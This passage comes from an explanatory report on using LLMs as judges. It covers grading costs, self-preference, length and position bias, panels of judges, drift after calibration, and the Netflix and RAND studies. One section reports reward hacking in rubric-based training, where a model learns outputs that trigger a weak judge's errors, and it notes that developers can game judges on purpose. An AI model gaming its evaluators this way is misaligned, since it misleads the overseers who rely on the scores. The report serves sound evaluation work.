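The study's prices cover only h and a in the formula above. Experts had already graded all the outputs, with two or three grading each essay, and Dev and colleagues acknowledge that a team without such grades would have to pay for them. The judge saves $299.81 on a batch of 47 essays, so it pays off on that batch only if building and checking it takes less than five hours of work at $60 an hour.

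The study is more useful for reducing the cost of building a judge. It compared several judge setups on the essays, the biology answers, 596 replies to harmful requests, and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA from a supplier. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of the grading scale.

| Task | Whole rubric in one prompt | Rubric split into parts | Model-rewritten rubric | DSPy-tuned prompt |
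|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

Giving the judge the experts' whole rubric in one prompt was the simplest method and was the best, or very close to it, on every task. Smaller models sometimes graded the biology answers better one rubric item at a time, perhaps because a long list of criteria overloaded them.

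The poor results for DSPy, the prompt optimiser, are weak evidence about tuning on real labels, because Dev and colleagues ran it on examples generated by a language model and suspect it overfitted to them. The models they used are also old by now. Still, a team should start with the plain rubric and pay an engineer for something more elaborate only if a test on its own labels shows a gain.

This study still needed experts to write the rubrics and supply every reference label. Dev and colleagues urge anyone who builds a benchmark to check its judge against domain experts before using it.

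### Two judges at Netflix

Netflix hosts hundreds of thousands of show synopses, usually several per show. *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Netflix TechBlog, 2026) describes how the company built LLM judges for them. Three expert writers first scored about 1,000 synopses each and explained their scores. At $6 a grade, those roughly 3,000 grades alone would cost about $18,000.

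The writers disagreed too often for their scores to be useful, so they held eight more rounds of about 50 synopses each. They switched from a four-point scale to pass/fail, consulted past examples and kept a searchable list of common errors. Netflix assembled the set of about 600 synopses that it uses as reference labels only after agreement between the writers reached about 80%.

Netflix reports that its judges agree with the writers at least 85% of the time. That can exceed the writers' own 80% agreement because each reference label combines several writers' scores. However, a language model combined the scores, and writers reviewed only the cases with substantial disagreement, so some of the judges' success may come from sharing that model's tendencies. Netflix also found that synopses with higher judge scores tended to attract more viewers and lose fewer of them soon after they started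 watching. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the labels, although it didn't come from a controlled experiment.

Netflix got poor results from a single prompt covering every criterion, so it built a separate judge for each one. Most of RAND's tasks called for one overall score, while Netflix needed a separate pass or fail on each criterion, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Netflix also had some judges score each synopsis five times and took the rounded average. This helped the tone and clarity judges, which reasoned at length before scoring, but not the precision judge, whose short explanations led to nearly the same score every time.

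The cost of repeated judging adds up at this scale. Judging 300,000 synopses on four criteria, five times each, at 0.4 cents a grade would cost $24,000. Netflix found that a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was slightly more accurate still on tone, but decided the gain didn't justify the cost.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of Netflix judges. These check one-sentence explanations of why a viewer might like a show, such as its resemblance to one they have watched. Netflix started with about 900 labelled explanations and built three judges, one for each criterion an explanation must meet. During a five-week trial, the judges graded hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. The whole system, including the model that wrote and revised the explanations,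 cost a few thousand dollars a week to run.

At least three people also labelled each of about 300 explanations every week. At $6 each, those 900 grades would cost $5,400. The real cost was probably lower, since a sentence takes less time to grade than an essay, but checking the judges may well have cost about as much as running them. At the same price, having one person grade each of 300,000 explanations a week would cost $1.8 million, so the judges were clearly worth building.

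The judges stayed within the range of the human raters throughout the trial, and Netflix never had to retune them. The weekly reading was still useful because reviewers found explanations that passed every criterion but were confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared a genre but came from very different cultures. Netflix's writing experts no longer grade most of the output, but they still decide what counts as good. When a problem like these recurs, they revise the guidelines and the team retunes the judges. Someone also has to approve each new rubric before it goes live.

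### Cheap ways to improve a judge

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, an ICML workshop paper, Lail and Markham (2026) compared several inexpensive ways to improve LLM judges. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a test in which the judge scores four responses from 1 to 10 and should give the best one the highest score. A tie for first place counts as a mistake. Costs are relative to the cost of having GPT-5.4 score each response once.

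| Judge | Scores per response | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

The added criterion costs almost nothing and is one sentence about what matters for that kind of task. For mathematics, the judge is told to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer.

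Averaging eight scores helped much more, especially with small models. Eight scores from GPT-5.4 cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges only once for reading the prompt. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the gain.

Part of that gain comes from how the test treats ties. With one score per response, GPT-5.4 produced ties on about 20% of examples, and averaging eight scores reduced this to 4.5%. A judge that passes or fails each answer doesn't have this problem, so the company should expect a smaller improvement. Lail and Markham also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have achieved some of the same gain in a single pass.

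Two other ideas weren't worth the money. Showing the judge a scored response as a reference point helped slightly with single scores but made no difference once the judge averaged eight scores. The researchers also tried using a cheap model first and calling an expensive one when the cheap model's scores varied a lot, but this variation was only a little better than chance at telling wrong judgments from right ones. One version of this approach reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost by averaging eight scores.

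For the company, one label costs as much as 1,500 machine grades, so even a small improvement in the judge can be worth paying for. If scoring each answer eight times raised the machine bill from $40 to $200, the company would need 27 fewer labels to recover the extra $160. To match the precision of 200 direct grades with that many fewer labels, the squared correlation between judge and specialist would have to rise from 0.36 to about 0.49. Using a small model for the eight scores might add only about $10, which the company would recover by saving two labels. Extra scores won't help, though, if the judge applies the refund policy incorrectly.

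Better labels can also improve a judge. Netflix asks its raters to give a reason whenever they fail an explanation. When the judge also fails it, a second model compares the judge's reason with the rater's, and the tuning program treats a right verdict with a wrong reason as a mistake to fix. In tests by Kong and colleagues, tuning with reasons improved specificity more than tuning on verdicts alone for two of the three criteria. The judge for the third had little room to improve. Writing a reason takes a rater longer, but it is probably worth the added expense when a team is already paying an expert to read the output.

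### Dividing a budget among judges

A team with several judges has to decide which of them should score each output, and how often. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) work out the answer in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, assuming that all the judges are right on average and differ only in price and random variation.

Suppose a cheap judge costs 0.4 cents per score, and its scores for an answer have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. An expensive judge costs 2 cents per score and has a standard deviation of 0.8. Ten cents buys 25 cheap scores, whose average has a standard deviation of 1.5 / √25 = 0.30, or five expensive scores, whose average has a standard deviation of 0.8 / √5 = 0.36. The cheap judge is the better buy, even though its individual scores are noisier.

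In general, the best judge for an output is the one with the lowest product of price and variance. Splitting the money for that output between judges never improves on this, so a panel is a waste if random variation is the only problem. Outputs that are harder to judge should get more money. To minimise total squared error, an output with four times the product of price and variance should get twice the budget.

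A team doesn't know the variances in advance, so the proposed method has every judge score every output a few times, estimates the variances from those scores, and uses them to divide the remaining budget. It adds a safety margin to each estimate because a judge that happens to give the same score twice can look more consistent than it is. In tests on simulated data and on a public set of chatbot answers, the method did better than dividing the budget equally.

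The rule makes a strong assumption that judges are right on average. A judge that gives every answer the same wrong score has no variance, so the rule would send it most of the work. Llama 3 8B would look like good value because it repeated its own scores 97% of the time, even though it scored responses 23 points too high. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that the assumption may hold approximately after calibration. The company would therefore have to use some of its labels to measure each judge's bias before it could safely choose judges on price and consistency.

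## Errors that one judge repeats across all outputs

A team has to measure a judge's bias because grading more outputs averages out random errors but leaves any error that all the grades share.

Suppose graders score the company's answers from 0 to 100, and a single score is typically 20 points off. If a different person grades each of N answers and their errors are independent, the average is typically off by 20/√N points. Now suppose one judge grades every answer and is also typically 20 points off, but its error combines a constant bias of 4 points with a random error that is typically 19.6 points (√(4² + 19.6²) = 20). Its average is typically off by √(4² + 19.6²/N) points.

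| Answers graded | Independent errors | One judge with a 4-point lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The judge is as accurate as a person on any one answer, but its average over 10,000 answers is only as accurate as the average of 25 independent grades (20/√25 = 4).

Direct grading has this advantage only when many people do it. The company's lone specialist also has a bias and applies it to all 200 answers. If 20 specialists had independent biases of typically 4 points, their average bias would typically be about 0.9 points (4/√20), though averaging would not remove tastes that all 20 share.

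The statistical corrections described earlier remove a judge's average bias for the model on which the team measured it. But many of the errors a judge repeats depend on who wrote an answer or how it reads, so they can change when the team evaluates something else.

### Preference for related models

LLM judges tend to favour answers from themselves or from models in the same family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether yes/no rubrics prevent this, partly on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark the test as passed if the code was its own as it was if the code came from an unrelated model.

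That ratio is high partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code, and it judged 97% of all tests correctly. Its own failures might also have been harder to spot. When the researchers compared only code that was similarly hard to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, but it was zero in the easiest group.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The Llama judges did not strongly favour their own family. Self-preference affected rubric items about communication more than items about accuracy, and items that penalise a fault more than items that reward a strength. The reference grades came from a majority vote of five models, so these figures are less certain than those for code.

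Judges seem to favour their own outputs partly because they recognise them, since judges that are better at identifying their own outputs tend to favour them more. But a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that many measurements of self-preference don't separate bias from correct judgment. The programming test does, because the correct verdicts are known.

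*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Nine of the 12 combinations of a judge and a related model showed self-preference of 5 to 11 percentage points. The exceptions make self-preference hard to predict, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked down GPT-4's by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

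Judges can also favour machine writing in general. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI systems, but a Qwen judge rated the human reviews at 310 and GPT-5.2's at 2,490 on a chess-style scale. A company that used such a judge to compare its AI assistant with its support staff would probably rate the staff far too low.

A human expert may favour a colleague's draft, or one written the way they would write it. Hiding the author's name removes much of this bias, but it helps less when the judge recognises the style. The company should at least choose a judge from a different model family than its assistant, and still check that judge for bias.

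### Preference for length and position

In the comparisons that Mikhailov and colleagues collected, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time and judges chose it 64.9% of the time. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so people's preference isn't necessarily a bias. For overall quality, the judges' extra preference for length was close to zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Judges also favoured longer answers more when asked which answer sounded natural than when asked which was relevant.

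Norman and colleagues found a much smaller length effect. Across 21 judges, including several released in early 2026, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was never above 0.011. They contrast this with reports from 2023 of large length effects. Newer judges may well have improved, but a correlation this close to zero is odd if people prefer longer answers. The two studies also used different answers and measures, so a team should test for length bias on its own outputs, especially if an update has made the assistant wordier.

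Position bias arises only when a judge compares two answers. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The bias can also vary with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in that study, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second.

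Human graders may also favor an answer because it comes first. The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* preferred the first answer in 58% to 64% of their untied judgments on every criterion except safety. They saw each pair in only one order, so the better answers may just have come first more often.

Position bias is cheap to fix. The judge can grade each pair in both orders, and the team can count the pair as a tie if the winner changes. Having people grade each pair twice would double the labelling bill, and they might remember the pair from the first time. The company's pass/fail judge grades one answer at a time, so it doesn't have this problem.

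### Leniency towards fluent but wrong answers

The judges in QEDBench passed many flawed proofs. Such leniency is the most worrying error for a company that wants to catch bad answers. *BiasScope* (2026) describes one form of it, in which a judge checks that the conclusion looks right but overlooks a fallacy in the reasoning. *CARE* (2026) cites evidence that judges also give too much credit for citations, numbers and a confident tone, even when these are irrelevant.

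A rubric narrows the room for this but doesn't close it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a judge passed a rubric item that three stronger models all rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe what had gone wrong and grouped the descriptions:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the item. If an item asks for the refund deadline and the form, for example, an answer might give only the deadline.
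- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had implied but never stated.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim.

In each case the judge filled in something missing that a strict reader would have marked as missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. So a better judge reduces the problem, and splitting an item that contains an "and" into two items would probably help with the most common type.

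People are also swayed by presentation. In the school assessments described earlier, bad handwriting sometimes misled human judges about the quality of the writing. A customer-support specialist may pass a smooth answer late in the afternoon that they would have failed in the morning. People's lapses vary from day to day and from person to person, but an LLM judge that misses a certain kind of gap will probably miss it in all 10,000 answers.

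### An expert's blind spot in the rubric

Some shared errors come from the expert. Suppose the rules on returning goods bought abroad changed in the spring and the expert hasn't noticed, so the rubric still contains the old rule. If 5% of the company's answers repeat that rule, the judge passes all 500 of them, and the score is up to five percentage points too high.

The calibration labels can't reveal this error, because the specialist who supplies them also believes the old rule. The judge and the specialist agree on those answers, so the measured bias is zero and no correction formula will change the score. Having the same specialist grade every output wouldn't help either. With three specialists, the other two might well know the new rule and outvote the first.

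A rubric keeps a specialist's blind spot even after the specialist has corrected it. The specialist may learn a new rule and apply it at work the same day, while the judge uses the old one until somebody edits the rubric. But a written rubric is easier to inspect than the assumptions in a colleague's head. A second specialist could read all of it in an hour, and one correction would fix every later grade.

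A judge often misses the same flaw in every output because its rubric doesn't check for it. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. They suggest that experts find it much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench's human-written rubrics, at 76% to 23%.

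Rubrics of this kind can penalise good work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had a model write rubrics for research writing and found that they marked experts down for deliberate omissions. The researchers then used examples of expert writing to revise the instructions for writing rubrics. On held-out examples, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human text and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's text. The revision was designed to favour the human text, so the result is better evidence that a rubric can reverse a judge's preference than that the new scores are right.

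The judge may also lack information that the expert takes for granted. For example, it is easy to forget that the judge needs a copy of the refund policy when the expert knows it by heart. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that what a judge was shown mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

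### Why a panel adds little

The usual remedy for one judge's errors is a panel of several, with the majority verdict as the grade. This works to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority label of 100 people as the reference. The average correlation between judges (φ) was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes, compared with nine if φ were zero. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

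The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Using models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between judges' errors, which averaged about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most similar pairs all came from different families. People's errors are correlated too, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these tasks, about twice what the nine LLM judges were worth.

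In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the exercise with 32 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on the same three language tasks and a separate set of comments that people had rated for toxicity. How many humans the panel is worth depends on what it is used for.

| What is measured | Three language tasks | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Effective votes for the majority label | 2.0–2.2 | 1.7 |
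| Human labels that would match the spread of human opinion as closely | 2.3–3.8 | 1.5 |
| Human labels that would have equally varied errors | 4.2–6.5 | 2.8 |

The middle row is probably the most useful. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, about 60% of judges should too. On average, 32 judges came about as close to the human share as one or two randomly chosen people would. The last row is higher because judges can err in different ways and still be far from human opinion on average. On the language tasks, the researchers project that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 human labels by the middle measure.

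Choosing the members well did more than adding members. The researchers tried every panel of five and of seven. In all eight cases, some panels were both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing at most two members of that panel raised the variety measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges removed were among the six most accurate and those added ranked 15th or lower, so the gain came from removing strong judges that duplicated each other. The accuracy gains are small, though, and probably overstated, because the researchers measured them on the same items they had used to choose the panels.

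These tasks all involve choosing a label. A panel might do better or worse on long answers, but the evidence so far is similar. In *PRIMEAPE*, a majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than the best one alone, and on 8.9% of comparisons all five agreed on a verdict that people had rejected. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), a panel's rankings had an average correlation of −0.067 with specialists' rankings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 0.467.

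*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that panels of judges usually improve on a single judge, while debates between judges often make judgments worse. This fits Kohli's results, because a panel can beat its average member without beating its best. A team with too few labels to identify the best judge can use a panel to avoid relying on the worst. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families also reduced self-preference, though it didn't eliminate it. But if all the judges use the specialist's rubric, they all apply the old rule on returns.

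### Optimising against the judge

A judge's repeated errors do more harm when developers use its score to decide what to build than when they use it only for evaluation.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Suppose the company tries ten new prompts for its assistant, and the judge scores each on 10,000 answers, which makes the noise negligible. True quality and the judge's bias vary independently between prompts, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring prompt will score about 4.4 points above average (1.54 × √(2² + 2²)), but only half of that is a real improvement. When the easy improvements run out, true quality varies less between prompts, so bias makes up more of each gain.

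Training a model on a judge's scores pushes it thousands of times toward whatever that judge scores highly. Earlier training methods that used learned scores in place of human ratings had the same effect. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which optimising such a score beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted source.

In a controlled experiment with rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. They varied only the judge that supplied the training scores, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models independently graded the results to provide reference grades. These three models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

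With the weak judge, training scores rose sharply while the reference scores improved much less and then stalled. Among the medical rubric items the model had newly learned to pass, the share that all three reference models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, the model's score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the training and reference scores stayed close, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

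*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that the weak judge's fixed leniency can't be why the reference score fell while the judge's score rose, because a fixed bias moves all of a judge's scores by the same amount. The model must have learned to produce outputs that trigger the judge's errors.

Some problems remained with the strong judge. The three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they compared the answers without a rubric. Training had made the answers about one point more complete on a seven-point scale, but nearly one point less accurate and almost three points less concise. Judges usually prefer longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is fairly convincing. The rubric probably caused the problem, because it mostly rewards answers for including things.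 However, each result comes from a single training run, and doctors might weigh completeness differently.

This can happen without training a model. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using a judge's feedback, but didn't show the judge the constraints the answers had to meet. On two kinds of task, the answers ended up worse than they started, and on one of them they got worse with every round.

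Anyone who benefits from a high score can also game a judge deliberately if they can learn how it behaves. People can be gamed too, but a developer can test far more answers on an LLM judge than on the specialist to find out what works. To protect itself, the company can use one judge for development and a different one for the reported score, and have the specialist label fresh answers from the version it plans to release. If the development judge's scores rise but the specialist's don't, the company should stop trusting the gain.

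### Labels that follow the judge

All of these checks depend on human labels that the judge hasn't influenced. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how seeing a model's suggestions first affects annotators, with 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Annotators adopted many of the suggestions, and the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. Using these labels to test the model raised its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

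When the specialist graded the company's 100 calibration answers independently, the judge had passed eight bad answers and failed four good ones, for a bias of four points. If the specialist had seen the verdicts first and gone along with half of those mistakes, the labels would include only four bad answers that the judge passed and two good ones that it failed. Agreement would rise from 88% to 94%, and the company would think its judge had improved. The measured bias would fall to two points, so the company would correct its score from 84% to 82% instead of 80%.

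Asking the judge to explain its verdicts doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators read judges' explanations without seeing the answers. When the verdict was wrong, 87% of the explanations clearly supported the wrong verdict and only 2% pointed to the right one. An explanation that supports a wrong verdict gives a busy specialist a reason to agree with it.

Blind labelling, where people grade each output before they see the judge's decision, avoids the problem. It may also add little time. Annotators in the 2025 experiment were more confident with suggestions but no faster, although their tasks were short and suggestions might save more time for a specialist reading long answers.

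The specialist can still benefit from seeing the judge's opinion after grading. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators made their own judgments before the researchers revealed the model's, and the comparison exposed several details that people had overlooked, such as an Italian diner's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian. If the company does the same, it should use the blind grade as the calibration label. If the specialist changes their mind after seeing the judge's verdict, it is worth having a second specialist grade the answer, also blind.

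## When models change and when outputs go back to people

Even blind labels cover only one judge's grades of one assistant's answers in one month. Premise 5 is that the judge stays valid as the graded models change.

### Four changes after calibration

A correction such as Rogan–Gladen can reuse old labels only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Four kinds of change can affect them.

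| What changes | Example | Do the old error rates still apply? | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | More customers ask about returns from abroad | Only if the judge is equally accurate on every kind of question | Labels on the new mix |
| The graded model | A new version of the assistant makes subtler mistakes | Often not | Labels on the new version's answers |
| The judge's model version | The provider replaces the model behind the judge | No | The new judge's grades on stored, labelled answers |
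| What experts want | The refund period gets shorter | No, and some stored labels are wrong too | A new rubric and new labels |

If a new mix of inputs changes only the share of good answers, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this for three kinds of model output, with an average bias below 0.7 points. But sensitivity and specificity are averages over different kinds of question, so they can change with the mix. Suppose the company's judge catches 80% of bad answers to routine questions and 40% of bad answers to complicated ones. Its specificity is 60% when bad answers are split equally between the two, but 50% when three quarters of them are to complicated questions. If 80% of all answers are still good after that shift, the judge will pass 86%, and correcting with the old error rates gives 83.6% instead of 80%.

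Changing the graded model can distort results much more. Fiedler tested the shortcut of measuring a judge's error rates on one model and applying them to another. In the biology comparison described earlier, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 13 points behind. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49.

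The correction made things worse because it divides the gap between two raw scores by Youden's J, which was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. With one shared set of error rates, the formula widens the gap but can't reverse it, so a wrong ranking stays wrong and looks more certain. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference. This doesn't catch every error, because in mathematics the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

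Replacing the judge's model is easier to deal with, because the company can run the new judge on its stored answers without paying for new labels. But the change can be hard to notice. MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and pupils and uses LLM judges to monitor them. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that a provider's upgrade to one judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff then had to spend time confirming that the tools hadn't got worse.

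*Who Drifted* (2026) points out that regrading stored answers helps distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the assistant, because a change in the assistant can't affect grades on old answers. The stored answers should resemble the ones the judge normally grades. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially built test set, but by only 0.11 on a broader one, and the smaller difference could be due to chance.

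Stored answers can't show when experts change what they want. If the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the judge will go on passing answers that promise 30, and its verdicts will still match the old labels. Criteria drift has the same effect more gradually. Someone has to edit the rubric and regrade the affected answers. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that a revised prompt can introduce mistakes on cases the judge used to grade correctly, so the company should rerun the judge on the unaffected answers too.

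### When every model is better than the judge

When a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, better models can also cause the reversed rankings discussed earlier. Here is one such judge grading two assistants on four yes/no questions.

| | Right answer | Judge's answer | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question 2 | No | No | No | No |
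| Question 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Question 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truly correct | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Score from the judge | | | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Both assistants are strictly better than the judge, meaning they get right everything it does and more. B answers every question correctly, but the judge ranks it below A because A makes the same mistake as the judge on question 4 and gets credit for it.

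Dorner and colleagues prove that the reversal is complete when every model is strictly better than the judge. On yes/no questions, the judge and a model agree when both are right, which happens as often as the judge is right, and when both are wrong, which happens as often as the model is wrong. The model's score is therefore

1 − (model's accuracy − judge's accuracy).

Each point of real improvement lowers the score by a point.

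One real model is rarely strictly better than another, but Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that better classifiers mostly get right what weaker ones get right. Questions with more than two possible answers weaken the effect, because two wrong answers needn't match. Even with an expert's rubric, a judge that has to fill gaps from its own knowledge could penalise an assistant for knowing more than the judge does. This becomes more likely as the assistant improves and the judge stays the same.

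### How long a fine-tuned judge lasts

A judge fine-tuned on labelled answers might become outdated sooner than one that works from a prompt, because its training answers come from particular models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in an ICLR paper, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, by fine-tuning three base models in three ways each, which gave nine kinds of judge. Each judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model to a difficult mathematics problem and had to pick the right one.

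The answers came from two groups of models. The older group solved 17–26% of the problems and the newer group 42–50%. The researchers trained one version of each judge on the older models' answers and another on the newer models'.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Old judge: newer models' answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Newer models' answers: new judge instead of old judge | +0.3 to +7.6 |
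| Older models' answers: new judge instead of old judge | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Unseen questions instead of questions from training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

Every old judge did worse on the newer models' answers, though some of that drop may be because the newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. The second row is better evidence that judges become outdated, because both judges graded the same answers and the one with up-to-date training did better in all nine cases. It was also nearly as good as the old judge on older answers, and sometimes better, so a team that retrains its judge can usually keep using it for older models.

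Teams may not have to retrain a judge from scratch. For one of the training methods, the researchers trained the old judge further on newer answers. Two of the three resulting judges came within a point of the fully retrained ones on newer answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

New questions often reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. The judges were less accurate on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, even though the answers to the familiar questions were also new to them. This suggests that a new product line could reduce a fine-tuned judge's accuracy more than an update to the company's assistant would. Singh and colleagues found similar patterns on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. However, both tests have definite right answers, and the study didn't include judges that rely only on a prompt, so its figures don't transfer directly to the company's judge.

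### Rechecks on fresh random samples

The company can calculate its monthly score without relying on old error rates. If the specialist labels a fresh random sample of this month's answers by this month's standards, tuned PPI corrects the average whichever of the four changes has occurred. Premise 5 is therefore false as a general claim, but for an average score, a team needs it to be true only when it stops labelling to save money.

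Checks also have to include outputs that passed, because a specialist who reads only the answers the judge fails won't see the bad ones it passes. Suppose 80% of 10,000 answers are good in each of two months, but the judge's specificity, the share of bad answers it fails, falls from 60% to 40%. The number of bad answers it passes then rises from 800 to 1,200.

| | Last month | This month |
|---|---|---|
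| Bad answers the judge fails | 1,200 | 800 |
| Good answers the judge fails | 400 | 400 |
| Answers sent to the specialist | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Bad answers the judge passes | 800 | 1,200 |

The specialist would see a shorter queue with fewer bad answers and might well conclude that the assistant had improved. The extra 400 bad answers that the judge now passes would never reach the queue.

Netflix avoids this by drawing its weekly sample from explanations that passed, ones that a model revised and ones that the system dropped. When the judge's agreement with the human raters falls far enough, the team retunes it. Kong and colleagues also watch how many explanations pass on the first attempt, because a lasting drop points to a problem with the model that writes them.

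A small random sample will keep the average correct but may not show what has gone wrong. Detecting the fall in specificity from 60% to 40% with 80% power takes about 97 bad answers from each period. The specialist's monthly sample of 100 random answers contains only about 20 bad ones, so the company would need roughly five months of labels on each side of the change.

Large failures are much easier to find. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined a judge in a telecoms system that turns questions into database queries. The judge's kappa with human labels was 0.04, barely better than chance, which even a small sample would have revealed. A different model reached 0.72. The researchers produced the human labels themselves, but a separate relabelling agreed well with theirs.

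### Letting the judge abstain

When the company needs a verdict on every answer, the specialist's time would be better used on answers the judge is likely to get wrong than on a random sample. The judge's own confidence is one way to find those answers. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let a judge abstain when it has low confidence about which of two outputs people would prefer.

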